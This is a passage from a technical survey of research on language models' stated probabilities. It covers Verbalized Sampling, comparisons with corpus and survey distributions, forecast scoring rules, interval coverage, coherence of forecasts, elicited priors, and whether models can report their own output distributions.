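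The coin and number tasks also favour the simpler explanation, because the models collapse even with nobody to impersonate, as with the digit probabilities of reasoning models. The character theory could explain this if the assistant has favourite numbers too, but then it predicts little that concentration alone doesn't. Grief-Albert and colleagues propose looking inside the models to see at which stage simulated people lose their variety and whether answers for different groups pass through the same internal representations. Their experiments compared only outputs, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

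## Asking for several answers with a probability on each

A survey question lists its possible answers, so the model only has to supply a percentage for each. "Name a US state" has 50 possible answers that the prompt doesn't list, and "tell me a joke about coffee" has no fixed set of answers. For prompts like these, the model has to supply both the answers and their probabilities.

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues, who trace collapse to raters' preference for typical text, published Verbalized Sampling, a method that asks a model for several answers with a probability on each. It changes only the prompt, so it works with any chat model. They claim that it makes replies more varied and that the probabilities a model writes can approximate the distribution it learned in pretraining. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

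### How Verbalized Sampling works

The researchers instructed the model to write five possible responses to each request, put a numeric probability on each, and sample them at random from the full distribution. The user's request followed unchanged. They collected 30 poems in six calls of five poems each. Longer lists brought more variety but lower quality, so the researchers used five candidates per call for creative writing and 20 for short factual answers.

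A user who needs only one answer can have software pick one at random, in proportion to the stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives five jokes with probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. These add up to 0.85, so the software picks the first joke with probability 0.30/0.85, or about 35%.

Another version of the prompt asks for unlikely answers, such as responses with a probability below 0.10. When Zhang and colleagues lowered this threshold in steps from 1 to 0.001, Gemini 2.5 Flash's poems, stories and jokes became more varied. The threshold can't literally refer to the probability of a particular poem, though, because even if a base model gave every token of a 100-token poem a probability of 0.5, the whole poem would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. At most, a number like 0.10 describes how common that kind of poem is.

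The argument for adding probabilities starts from a model that has collapsed completely. If $\pi(z)$ is the probability that the model writes the whole reply $z$, and $P(y \mid z)$ is the chance that the software then picks answer $y$ from it, the final answer has the distribution

$$P(y) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,P(y \mid z)$$

A fully collapsed model always writes the same reply, so the sum has a single term. If the prompt asked for one answer, that answer gets all the probability. If it asked for a plain list of five different answers, each gets 20%. If it asked for five answers with probabilities, each gets the probability the model wrote beside it.

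Zhang and colleagues prove that in the last case $P(y)$ can equal the base model's distribution. Their proof sets the written numbers equal to the base model's probabilities and then shows that the draws match. This shows that the format can represent the right distribution, but it doesn't show that a model will write it. The limit on plain lists holds only if the answers are all different. GPT-4o's lists of 20 matched uneven targets closely because they could repeat an answer.

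### How much variety it adds

The table gives diversity scores (average differences in meaning, out of 100) for poems, stories and jokes, averaged over the models the researchers tested.

| | One answer per call | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer. Asking for a list of answers without probabilities produced most of this gain, from 59% of it for stories to 89% for jokes. A model writing the fifth joke in a list can avoid repeating the first four, whether or not it gives probabilities.

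Human raters, who scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), gave somewhat different results. For stories, single answers scored 2.74, plain lists 2.76 and Verbalized Sampling 3.06. Poems showed a similar pattern (1.90, 2.07 and 2.39), but for jokes the plain list accounted for nearly all of the improvement (1.83, 2.93 and 3.01). Asking for probabilities therefore seems to change what a model writes, at least in longer pieces.

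When asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three times about a woman named Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about an email from a departing friend, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the poems about equally good with both methods, although smaller models lost some quality. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

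Post-training also reduces the variety of answers less when models use Verbalized Sampling. After preference training, Tulu-3's poems kept about two thirds of the base model's variety with this method, but less than a quarter when the model wrote one poem per call.

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), which examines about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models, partly supports this picture. The models often repeated themselves on common forms and topics but also produced novel poems without any special prompt, so the paper attributes the repetition to "laziness" rather than lost ability. If so, Verbalized Sampling is one way to reach variety that ordinary sampling also reaches, but far more slowly, given that the study had nearly 70,000 poems per model on average.

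*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested the effect of asking for a weight on each answer in a different task, where models gave five estimates of how likely a statement was. With two OpenAI models, the spread of the five estimates roughly halved when the prompt didn't ask for weights. This agrees with the human ratings of poems and stories, since asking for weights changed the answers themselves.

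### What the attached numbers contribute

The diversity scores count every candidate equally, whatever its stated probability, so a model that attached random numbers to the same poems would get the same score. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking for a "percentage" or a "confidence" instead of a "probability". Each wording increased variety, so the benefit doesn't seem to require the model to treat the number as a frequency.

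Their dialogue experiment supports the same conclusion. Models played people whom a persuader asks to donate to the charity Save the Children. At each turn the model wrote several possible replies and software chose one. Two designs worked best. One used five candidates and chose in proportion to their stated probabilities, while the other let the model decide how many candidates to write and chose among them at random. With Verbalized Sampling, the donations came closer to those in 200 real conversations, and GPT-4.1 did as well as a small model that the researchers had trained on such conversations. But since one of the two best designs ignored any probabilities the model stated, the results are weak evidence about whether those probabilities were accurate.

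Some evidence suggests that the probabilities carry information. Jhang asked for the five weighted estimates before and after showing the model a sentence that people had labelled as making the statement more or less likely. In 14 of 15 model configurations, the weighted average moved further in the labelled direction than the unweighted average of the same estimates, and the estimate with the largest weight moved furthest. But the labels give only a direction, so a large movement could be an overreaction. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Wang and Stengel-Eskin in which the confidences that models put on alternative answers often added up to more than 1. Dividing each confidence by the total makes them add up to 1, but doesn't show which ones were too high.

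Judging the numbers themselves requires a question with a known set of answers and a distribution to compare them with.

### Fifty states and a web corpus

Zhang and colleagues used the prompt "Name a US state". They told Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to write all possible answers, each with its probability relative to the full distribution, and averaged the stated probabilities over ten replies. Neither model's training data is public, so as a proxy the researchers counted how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, a public collection of roughly 900 million web documents. They also collected ten plain lists of states and 500 single answers from each model.

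They compared the results using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For corpus frequencies $P$ and a model's distribution $Q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit.

| Request | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One state per call | 16.16 | 14.89 |
| Plain list of states | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All states with probabilities | 0.12 | 0.13 |

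When Claude 4 Sonnet had to name one state, it named California about 95% of the time. These direct answers are certainly far from the corpus frequencies, but the resulting divergence of 16.16 depends partly on an arbitrary choice. The formula gives infinity if the model never names a state that occurs in the corpus, so a finite value requires replacing the zeros with some tiny number. Making that number ten times smaller would raise the divergence by about 2.

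The plain list is the more useful comparison. It names every state once, which makes it a uniform guess, and its KL divergence is 0.44. The stated probabilities have a divergence of 0.12, about 70% lower, but that is still not a close match by the standards of the survey results. A divergence of 0.12 guarantees only that the total variation distance is below 0.25. A single reply would do worse on average than the published figure, because the KL divergence of an averaged distribution is never larger than the average of the separate divergences.

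Zhang and colleagues describe the test as a proof of concept on a simple task. Jhang says an appendix to their paper extends the test to countries and programming languages by correlating stated probabilities with corpus frequencies, but gives no figures. The October 2025 version of the paper covers only the states. A correlation would also be a weaker test. If a model halved every gap between the true percentages, its distribution would be much too flat but would still correlate perfectly with the corpus.

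A broader experiment used 40 questions, each with at least 20 correct answers, and collected 100 answers per method. The average KL divergence from corpus frequencies was 14.4 for single answers, 4.3 for plain lists and 3.5 for Verbalized Sampling. Single answers covered 10% of the correct answers, lists 64% and Verbalized Sampling 67%. The researchers counted how often each answer appeared and ignored the stated probabilities, so the result concerns coverage. The counts also couldn't have reproduced a sharply peaked distribution, because the 100 answers came from five replies of 20, and if no reply repeats an answer, even the most common one can't exceed 5%.

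### Remembered frequencies or an informed guess

Zhang and colleagues cite the match on states as evidence that asking for probabilities recovers the distribution from pretraining. But a model could score well without storing how often each name appeared in its pretraining data. People write more about large and famous states, so a model could derive plausible percentages from stored population figures.

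The states' shares of the population in the 2020 census are about as uneven as their shares of the corpus counts, with KL divergences from an even split of about 0.45 and 0.44. Four of the five most frequent names in the corpus (New York, California, Texas and Florida) are also the four most populous states. Zhang and colleagues compared the stated probabilities only with a uniform guess. Without a score for a guess based on population, we can't tell whether the score of 0.12 reflects anything beyond general knowledge.

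This is compatible with the theory, which predicts that a collapsed model will give its most typical reply when asked for states with probabilities. Web pages that list a percentage for every state are presumably mostly about things like population and votes, so the most typical reply could well be a rough population table.

Washington, the fifth name, can help distinguish the two explanations. It ranks third in the corpus counts but 13th in population, probably because the count includes the capital city and the first president. A model that stated a high probability for Washington would be following word frequency, and one that stated about 2% would be following population. One state is weak evidence, but a test with many such mismatches could be decisive.

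The frequency of state names in web text is also an imperfect target, because it differs from how often a base model would give each name in reply to "Name a US state". Mentions of George Washington, for example, make "Washington" more frequent in web text but should hardly affect how often the model gives it as an answer. The theory is about the base model's answers, which researchers could measure directly for open-weight models. They would give the base model the question, compute the probability of each state's name, and compare the results with what the post-trained version states. Zhang and colleagues ran the states test on two closed models, whose base versions are not available for this check.

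### Flights from Indianapolis

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, compared single choices with stated distributions on a much longer list of answers. Their prompts described a traveller, named a departure airport and listed 300 US airports as possible destinations. The model had to decide which airports to give any probability. In the main experiment, its first reply for Indianapolis included 19 of them.

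In a pilot study, Llama-3.3-70B chose one destination from Indianapolis in each of 300 separate calls. At temperature 0.2 it chose Chicago O'Hare every time. At temperature 1 it chose O'Hare in 97% of calls and Chicago Midway in the rest. When the same model stated distributions instead, about 20 replies at each temperature covered 34 or 35 destinations in total. Their spread was comparable to an even split among 16 airports at temperature 0.2 and 19 at temperature 1.

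The researchers measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence, unlike KL divergence, stays finite when one distribution gives an answer zero probability. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1. The divergence between single choices and stated distributions was 0.64 at temperature 0.2 and 0.61 at temperature 1.

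The two methods may still agree on the favourite. If all the single choices are O'Hare, a JS divergence of 0.64 implies that the stated distribution gave O'Hare about 18%, and the total variation distance is 0.82. That 18% is close to the average of this model's largest share in the main experiment, 17%. The model thus seems to pick its most probable option every time, as with GPT-4o's 200 A's. The pilot covers only one model and one departure airport, but the result is too extreme to be sampling noise.

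Huang and colleagues had no data on what travellers prefer, so they couldn't show that either method is accurate. They tested whether stated distributions are reproducible, and found that they largely are within a single model. The most probable destinations settled after a few replies, while the unlikely ones kept changing. The low temperature of 0.2 makes replies more reproducible, but the pattern also held with random sampling switched off.

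Different models disagreed much more. The researchers compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using 20 descriptions of travellers. Each pair of models shared a top destination for only 5% to 30% of the travellers. The average JS divergences between their stated distributions were 0.52 to 0.72 on the base-2 scale, about as large as the gap between single choices and stated distributions in the pilot. The divergences for a single prompt, which are fairer to compare with the pilot, were 0.25 to 0.48. Models of different sizes within the Qwen and Mistral families also differed clearly, by 0.20 to 0.40.

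This disagreement counts against the idea that stated probabilities simply replay the training text. Meta trained the three Llama models on largely the same data, so if they were replaying it faithfully, their probabilities should be similar. Some of the disagreement may come from the smallest model's weaker ability, and from the fact that text reflects a traveller's preferences less directly than it does the frequency of a name. But the 70B and 405B models, both large, also chose different top destinations for most travellers, so at least one of them must be wrong about those travellers, even if it repeats its answer consistently.

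## Asking for event probabilities and for ranges of numbers

Percentages for future events and estimates of unknown quantities are easier to check than percentages for travellers' preferences, because each event eventually happens or doesn't and each quantity has one true value. A single outcome can't confirm a 70% forecast, so researchers score forecasts over many questions.

### The formats

The last three rows of this table express one invented forecast in three ways. The question, from Qin and Andriushchenko's *QuantSightBench* (2026), is how far the world's silver supply will fall short of demand in 2025, in millions of ounces.

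| Format | Example of a reply |
|---|---|
| One percentage | 70% that the bill passes |
| Several guesses with probabilities | Canberra 75%, Sydney 15% |
| Full distribution over candidates | A 60%, B 25%, C 10%, D 5% |
| Interval | 90% sure that the shortfall is between 90 and 200 |
| Percentiles (quantiles) | 5th: 90, 25th: 120, 50th: 140, 75th: 160, 95th: 200 |
| Named curve | Normal, mean 140, standard deviation 33 |

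The 5th percentile is the value that the shortfall has a 5% chance of falling below.

Models can also express probabilities in words, but the words don't correspond to fixed numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to convert 11 probability expressions into numbers. "Possible" averaged about 51%, compared with 37% in a synthesis of human studies. "Probable" and "improbable" added up to 91% for the models and 84% for people.

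Lin and colleagues coined the term "verbalized probability" in 2022. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers, using about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. When they tested it on arithmetic questions with several correct answers, its stated confidence had a mean squared error of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for token probabilities and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, its stated confidence did no better than the constant guess (0.155 against 0.153), and token probabilities did best (0.104).

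Later researchers asked models for their confidence without training them first. Jhang reports that Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, and usually a multiple of five.

### Scoring a yes/no forecast

The standard measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

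Here $p_i$ is the forecast, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event's true probability is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The forecaster can affect only the first term, so stating $p=q$ gives the best expected score. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. To measure this, researchers sort forecasts into bins by stated probability and average the gaps between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because if 30% of all the events happen, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, penalizes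 that as well. It gives this forecaster 0.21, where 0 is perfect.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. It scored 0.152 on 1,587 yes/no questions from prediction markets and public datasets, well below 0.25.

### Several guesses instead of one

Asking a model for alternative answers might reduce overconfidence, since it then has to assign some probability to answers other than its favourite. The results that Jhang reviews are mixed. Xiong and colleagues found that asking for several guesses with probabilities reduced calibration error. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one improved its calibration on science questions and common misconceptions, but worsened it on trivia. In 2025, Wang and colleagues asked for probabilities that add up to 1 over the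 candidate answers. This improved calibration and Brier scores on several datasets with a closed set of answers, especially for smaller models, but made both worse for Qwen3-4B on a set of hard mathematics problems.

One possible explanation is that the format works when the model can name the plausible alternatives. A hard mathematics problem has endless possible answers, and the model's list may not include the right one. When a model is usually right, moving probability away from its first choice can also make it underconfident.

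Jhang's own experiment, *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether a single percentage responds to evidence better than the five weighted estimates described earlier. The main tests used up to 240 situations, each with one sentence that strengthened a conclusion and one that weakened it. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby weakens that conclusion.

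The average movement in the right direction is $(p_S-p_W)/2$, where $p_S$ is the probability after the strengthening sentence and $p_W$ is the probability after the weakening one. The starting probability cancels out. When giving a single percentage, all 15 model configurations moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. For the three main models, the table compares single percentages with weighted averages of five estimates. An extreme answer is at most 5% or at least 95%.

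| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |

The situations have no known true probabilities, so the data can't show whether 97% or 85% was closer, or whether fewer extreme answers meant better calibration. The small models used the evidence less well when they gave five estimates. OLMo-2's answers moved in the wrong direction for about 40% of sentences, up from about 16% with a single estimate. GPT-6.1 Sol did only slightly worse with five estimates, so the format seems safer with a stronger model.

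### Forecasts that contradict each other

Researchers usually ask each question in a separate call, so the probabilities of an event and its opposite need not add up to 1. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked models whether a text had a certain label and, separately, whether it did not. Over 480 such pairs, the sum of the two probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B stated differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. The average difference was 0.293 for probabilities taken from the model's first token, "yes" or "no". By that measure, "no" was more likely than "yes" for both questions in 196 pairs.

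The stated probabilities were within 0.1 of the correct total in 88% of pairs. The average miss was 0.122, so the other pairs must have missed by at least 0.28 on average. The model's answers were therefore usually close to consistent but occasionally far off. Li and colleagues had switched off the model's reasoning, and they also cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities added up almost perfectly.

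GPT-5.1 did much worse in Yuan and colleagues' test, where its forecasts for an event and its opposite were typically inconsistent by about 0.22. Each call ran its own news search, so the two forecasts may have relied on different articles.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures the incoherence of any set of forecasts, not just those for an event and its opposite, by the largest profit that someone betting against them could guarantee. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. Someone who bets a third of a unit on each range and a third against the combination gains $(0.8167-0.7833)/3 = 0.011$ whatever happens.

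This guaranteed profit per unit staked equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of forecasts $c$, measured at the forecast that has to change most:

$$\ell(p) = \min_{c\ \text{coherent}}\ \max_i |c_i - p_i|$$

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 related events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The probabilities of an event and its opposite would have to add up to 1.4 or 0.6 to give a profit of 0.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models were usually more accurate. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster can be coherent and still be certain of something absurd.

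Random variation between calls explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Asking about all 14 events in one query removed nearly all of the incoherence. The model can adjust later answers in a reply to fit earlier ones, as with batches of random numbers, so coherence within one reply doesn't show that separate calls would agree.

Adjusting a model's probabilities afterwards to make them consistent doesn't always improve the forecast of interest. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its opposite 0.5. The nearest pair that adds up to 1 is 0.6 and 0.4. If the event happens, the adjustment reduces the pair's total squared error from 0.34 to 0.32 but raises the first forecast's squared error from 0.09 to 0.16.

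In Yuan and colleagues' test, moving GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest coherent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Fine-tuning a smaller model to revise related forecasts together, after reading the reasoning behind each, improved it by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%, so comparing the evidence mattered more than making the forecasts coherent. Some of the benefit may also come from running the forecaster on several related questions, since averaging ten runs on the same question improved the score by 6.6%.

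### Round numbers and stray remarks

Models use only a small part of a 0–100 scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence in answers to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. For each model, three values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100 for 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

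A coarser scale, from 0 to 20, worked slightly better than the usual one. Every model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better. GPT-5.2's score for this rose from 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 means that confidence reflects all the information available from the task itself. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the replies stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range.

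If token probabilities are available, averaging over the digits that the model might have written gives finer values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) does this. Suppose a model writes "95%" after giving the first digit a probability of 0.8 of being 9 and 0.2 of being 8. Averaging 95% and 85% with those weights gives 93%. This makes the numbers more varied, but it can't correct a model that is overconfident throughout.

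Irrelevant remarks can also change forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar added notes from the person asking, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of these notes, including one that mentioned having had coffee, made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent. A note giving a gut feeling of "around 70%" caused one of the largest increases in incoherence. Such a number could cause incoherence by pulling the probabilities of an event and its opposite towards 70% at the same time.

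Other changes of wording should affect the answer. Jhang presented the same evidence as something "you learned" or something that "someone said". Hearsay deserves less weight, and as expected, it reduced the average movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of 15 configurations. But the three main models also moved in the wrong direction more often, which distrust of the source can't explain by itself. For OLMo-2, the share of movements in the wrong direction rose from 16% to 22%.

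### From percentiles to a scored distribution

The silver forecast gives five percentiles: 90, 120, 140, 160 and 200. The simplest way to turn them into a distribution is to spread the probability evenly between neighbouring values, so that 20% lies between 90 and 120, 25% between 120 and 140, and so on. The chance of a shortfall above 150 is then the 25% above 160 plus half of the 25% between 140 and 160, or 37.5%. Spreading the 5% at each end requires assuming how far the values extend. Another option is to fit a curve, such as a normal distribution with mean 140 and standard deviation 33, whose percentiles are each within six of the stated value.

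The actual shortfall was 117.6 million ounces. Pinball loss scores each percentile separately. For a forecast $q$ of the percentile at level $\tau$ (0.05 for the 5th) and an outcome $y$, it is

$$L_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

For the 95th percentile, an outcome above the forecast adds 19 times as much loss per unit as one below it, because such outcomes should be rare. The forecaster minimizes the expected loss by stating the true percentile. The table shows the scores for the silver forecast and a narrower one with the same median.

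| Percentile | Wide forecast | Loss | Narrow forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 90 | 1.4 | 130 | 11.8 |
| 25th | 120 | 1.8 | 137 | 14.6 |
| 50th | 140 | 11.2 | 140 | 11.2 |
| 75th | 160 | 10.6 | 143 | 6.4 |
| 95th | 200 | 4.1 | 150 | 1.6 |
| Average | | 5.8 | | 9.1 |

If the shortfall had been 141, the narrow forecast would have won, with an average loss of 0.6 against 3.2.

When a model gives only an interval, researchers often use the Winkler interval score. For a 90% interval, this is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The wide forecast's interval, 90 to 200, contains the outcome, so it scores its width, 110. The narrow one, 130 to 150, misses the outcome by 12.4 and scores $20 + 20 \times 12.4 = 268$.

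For a full distribution, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the Brier score to every threshold. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most $x$, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}[x\ge y]\big)^2\,dx$$

The bracketed indicator is 1 when $x$ is at least as large as the outcome and 0 otherwise.

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. For 90% intervals, it should be 90%. A forecaster can get high coverage by giving uselessly wide intervals, so researchers also report a score that penalizes width.

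### How often the intervals contain the answer

Forecasting benchmarks for models mostly ask yes/no or multiple-choice questions. Qin and Andriushchenko instead assembled 1,000 questions about numbers that would become known between September 2025 and January 2026, and let models search earlier news. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) introduced FermiEval, which uses rough estimation problems whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models for 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs.

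| Study | Models | Stated level | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Small commercial models, such as GPT-4o-mini | 99% | About 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | Eleven, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Eleven, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |

The questions differ too much to compare the models across studies, but all the models gave intervals that were too narrow. The very low coverage in Hobor and colleagues' study may be partly due to the prompt, which asked for a percentage and a "95% confidence interval". In survey reports, that phrase usually describes sampling error, which for 500 respondents is at most about four points either way. A model that used the phrase in this sense would give a narrow interval even if it was unsure of the percentage.

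Models also respond weakly to the confidence level in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini's intervals on FermiEval contained the answer 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. Epstein and colleagues propose that a model uses only a slice of its own distribution and treats it as the whole. If the slice held 65% of the probability, a 99% interval would cover 64% and a 90% interval would cover 59%, which is roughly what they observed. But a model that gave much the same interval at every level would produce similar figures, so they don't establish that the model has a wider distribution.

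The theory also implies that pooling many intervals could recover the full distribution, because each call would reflect a different part of it. Pooling can't work for a model that gives the same interval every time.

GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities are better evidence that the model has information its stated answers don't use. Epstein and colleagues had it write only the power of ten, read the probabilities of the possible numbers, and built intervals from them. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% for the 90%, 95% and 99% intervals. The new intervals were wider, and their Winkler score was better at 95% and 99% but worse at 90%. In this test, the prompt asked for a best guess, and the model spread its probability over several guesses. On survey questions, stated distributions were more accurate than token probabilities, so the better method depends on the task.

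More reasoning does not reliably improve coverage. In Hobor and colleagues' tests, greater reasoning effort made intervals wider relative to the estimates without significantly improving coverage. Model capability mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43% coverage, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was under 10%. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, more reasoning effort raised the coverage of Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73% but had no consistent effect on that of GPT-5.1.

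Searching the web improved forecasts of future quantities, particularly for weaker models. But in a small test by Hobor and colleagues, searching more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error. The statistics in that test came from raw data and seldom appear online, so the searches may have found figures for a different group or year.

Conformal prediction can correct the coverage without changing the model. Epstein and colleagues took questions with known answers and measured how far each answer lay outside its interval. They widened all new intervals by the amount that would have captured the required share of those answers. Coverage came close to the stated level, and the average Winkler score for 99% intervals fell by more than half. The coverage guarantee holds only on average, for new questions of the same kind. Widening every interval equally doesn't show which questions the model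 is most likely to get wrong.

### Estimates as a starting point for data

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a distribution for an unknown quantity before any data arrive. Statisticians combine it with data to get an updated distribution, the posterior. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can supply useful priors for 178 averages and proportions calculated from databases on health, jobs and company finance. Many of these described unusual groups, such as adults with diabetes whose blood mercury is within a certain range. For each one, models chose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and gave its parameters.

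The researchers compared each prior with an estimate from a few randomly chosen records. Overall, the priors were about as accurate as estimates from five records, but this varied by subject. Priors from OpenAI's o4-mini were closer to the truth than five-record estimates for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the financial ones and 37% of those on jobs. Against 30-record estimates, they were closer for 38%, 51% and 9%. The financial figure probably stayed at 51% because a few companies raise enormous sums, so even 30 records give a poor estimate of the average.

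A prior of this quality is still useful when data are scarce. In about 70% of cases for all three subjects, combining five records with o4-mini's priors gave a result closer to the truth than combining the same records with an uninformative prior.

The priors were also often too narrow. For the financial statistics, even the best models needed a range of three standard deviations either side of the mean to include 80% of the true values, compared with 1.3 under a normal curve.

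Curve parameters are easy to get wrong. For a lognormal curve, the first parameter is the logarithm of the median, so a model that writes 30 for a median of $30 has instead given a median of about $10 trillion. The *OpenEstimate* prompt includes a warning about this mistake. Asking for five percentiles, or for a mean and standard deviation, made little difference to the results of GPT-4o and o4-mini, so their errors seem to come from the estimates rather than the format.

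## Whether models can report their own output distribution

A question such as "If you received this prompt 100 times, how often would you answer A?" is about the model's own output distribution, so a researcher can check the reply by sending the prompt 100 times. For GPT-4o's 70/30 prompt, the correct reply is "every time".

A model has no obvious way to look up its own output distribution. Asking how it would respond to a prompt means giving it a different prompt, and even if the new prompt quotes the original, the surrounding text changes what the model computes. The model could rely on descriptions of language models in its training data, or it could partly work through the original task and predict the result. If it normally reasons before answering, its answers also depend on reasoning it hasn't written yet.

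### When the stated favourite is not the model's answer

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, used the World Values Survey, as they had in their earlier comparison of 66 countries. They asked three open-weight models with 32 to 72 billion parameters to answer as a typical respondent from each country, and read the token probabilities of the option letters. They also asked the models to state the whole distribution of answers for each country. The most probable answer differed between the two methods on 37% of questions.

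The distributions also differed in shape. On an entropy scale where 0 means a single answer and 1 an even split, people's answers averaged 0.766. When prompts named no country, the models' token probabilities scored 0.17 to 0.51, which is far too concentrated, and their stated distributions scored 0.83 to 0.87, which is slightly too flat. The larger models in Kambhatla and colleagues' study seem to have erred in the opposite direction on the same survey.

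Stated distributions matched people better overall than token probabilities did because of how they spread probability across the answers. Their top answers were no better. Liu and colleagues scored each method's top answer against the most common human answer, with 1 for an exact match and partial credit for a near miss. The average over the three models was 0.787 for token probabilities and 0.788 for stated distributions.

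Some of the mismatches may mean little. In a flat distribution such as 30/28/22/20, a shift of two or three points can change the most likely answer. A model's preference for certain option letters could also change the top token without reflecting any opinion.

Liu and colleagues call the stated distribution the model's "knowledge" and the token probabilities its "behavior", and conclude that the two don't match. Such a mismatch could mean that the model can't predict its own answers, or that it correctly interpreted the question as being about people.

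Their prompt favours the second reading because it asks for the distribution of answers from the group, based on the model's understanding of "how humans may respond". The 37% figure therefore compares describing a population with answering as one member of it. It can't show that a model is wrong about itself, because the prompt didn't ask the model about its own answers.

### A mixture of the two distributions

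Liu and colleagues propose combining the token probabilities and the stated distribution:

$$D = w\,D_{\text{token}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{stated}}$$

They fit the weight $w$ by minimizing a loss with two terms. If $t$ is the answer with the highest token probability, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TV}(D, D_{\text{stated}}) + \lambda \max\!\left(0,\ \max_{k \ne t} D(k) - D(t)\right)$$

The first term keeps the mixture close to the stated distribution. The second term is zero when $t$ is also the mixture's top answer, and otherwise grows as $t$ falls further behind the top answer. $\lambda$ sets how heavily a disagreement counts.

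Since $D - D_{\text{stated}} = w\,(D_{\text{token}} - D_{\text{stated}})$, the first term equals $w$ times the distance between $D_{\text{token}}$ and $D_{\text{stated}}$, so it penalizes larger values of $w$. The fit favors a weight just large enough to put the model's own top answer first on most questions.

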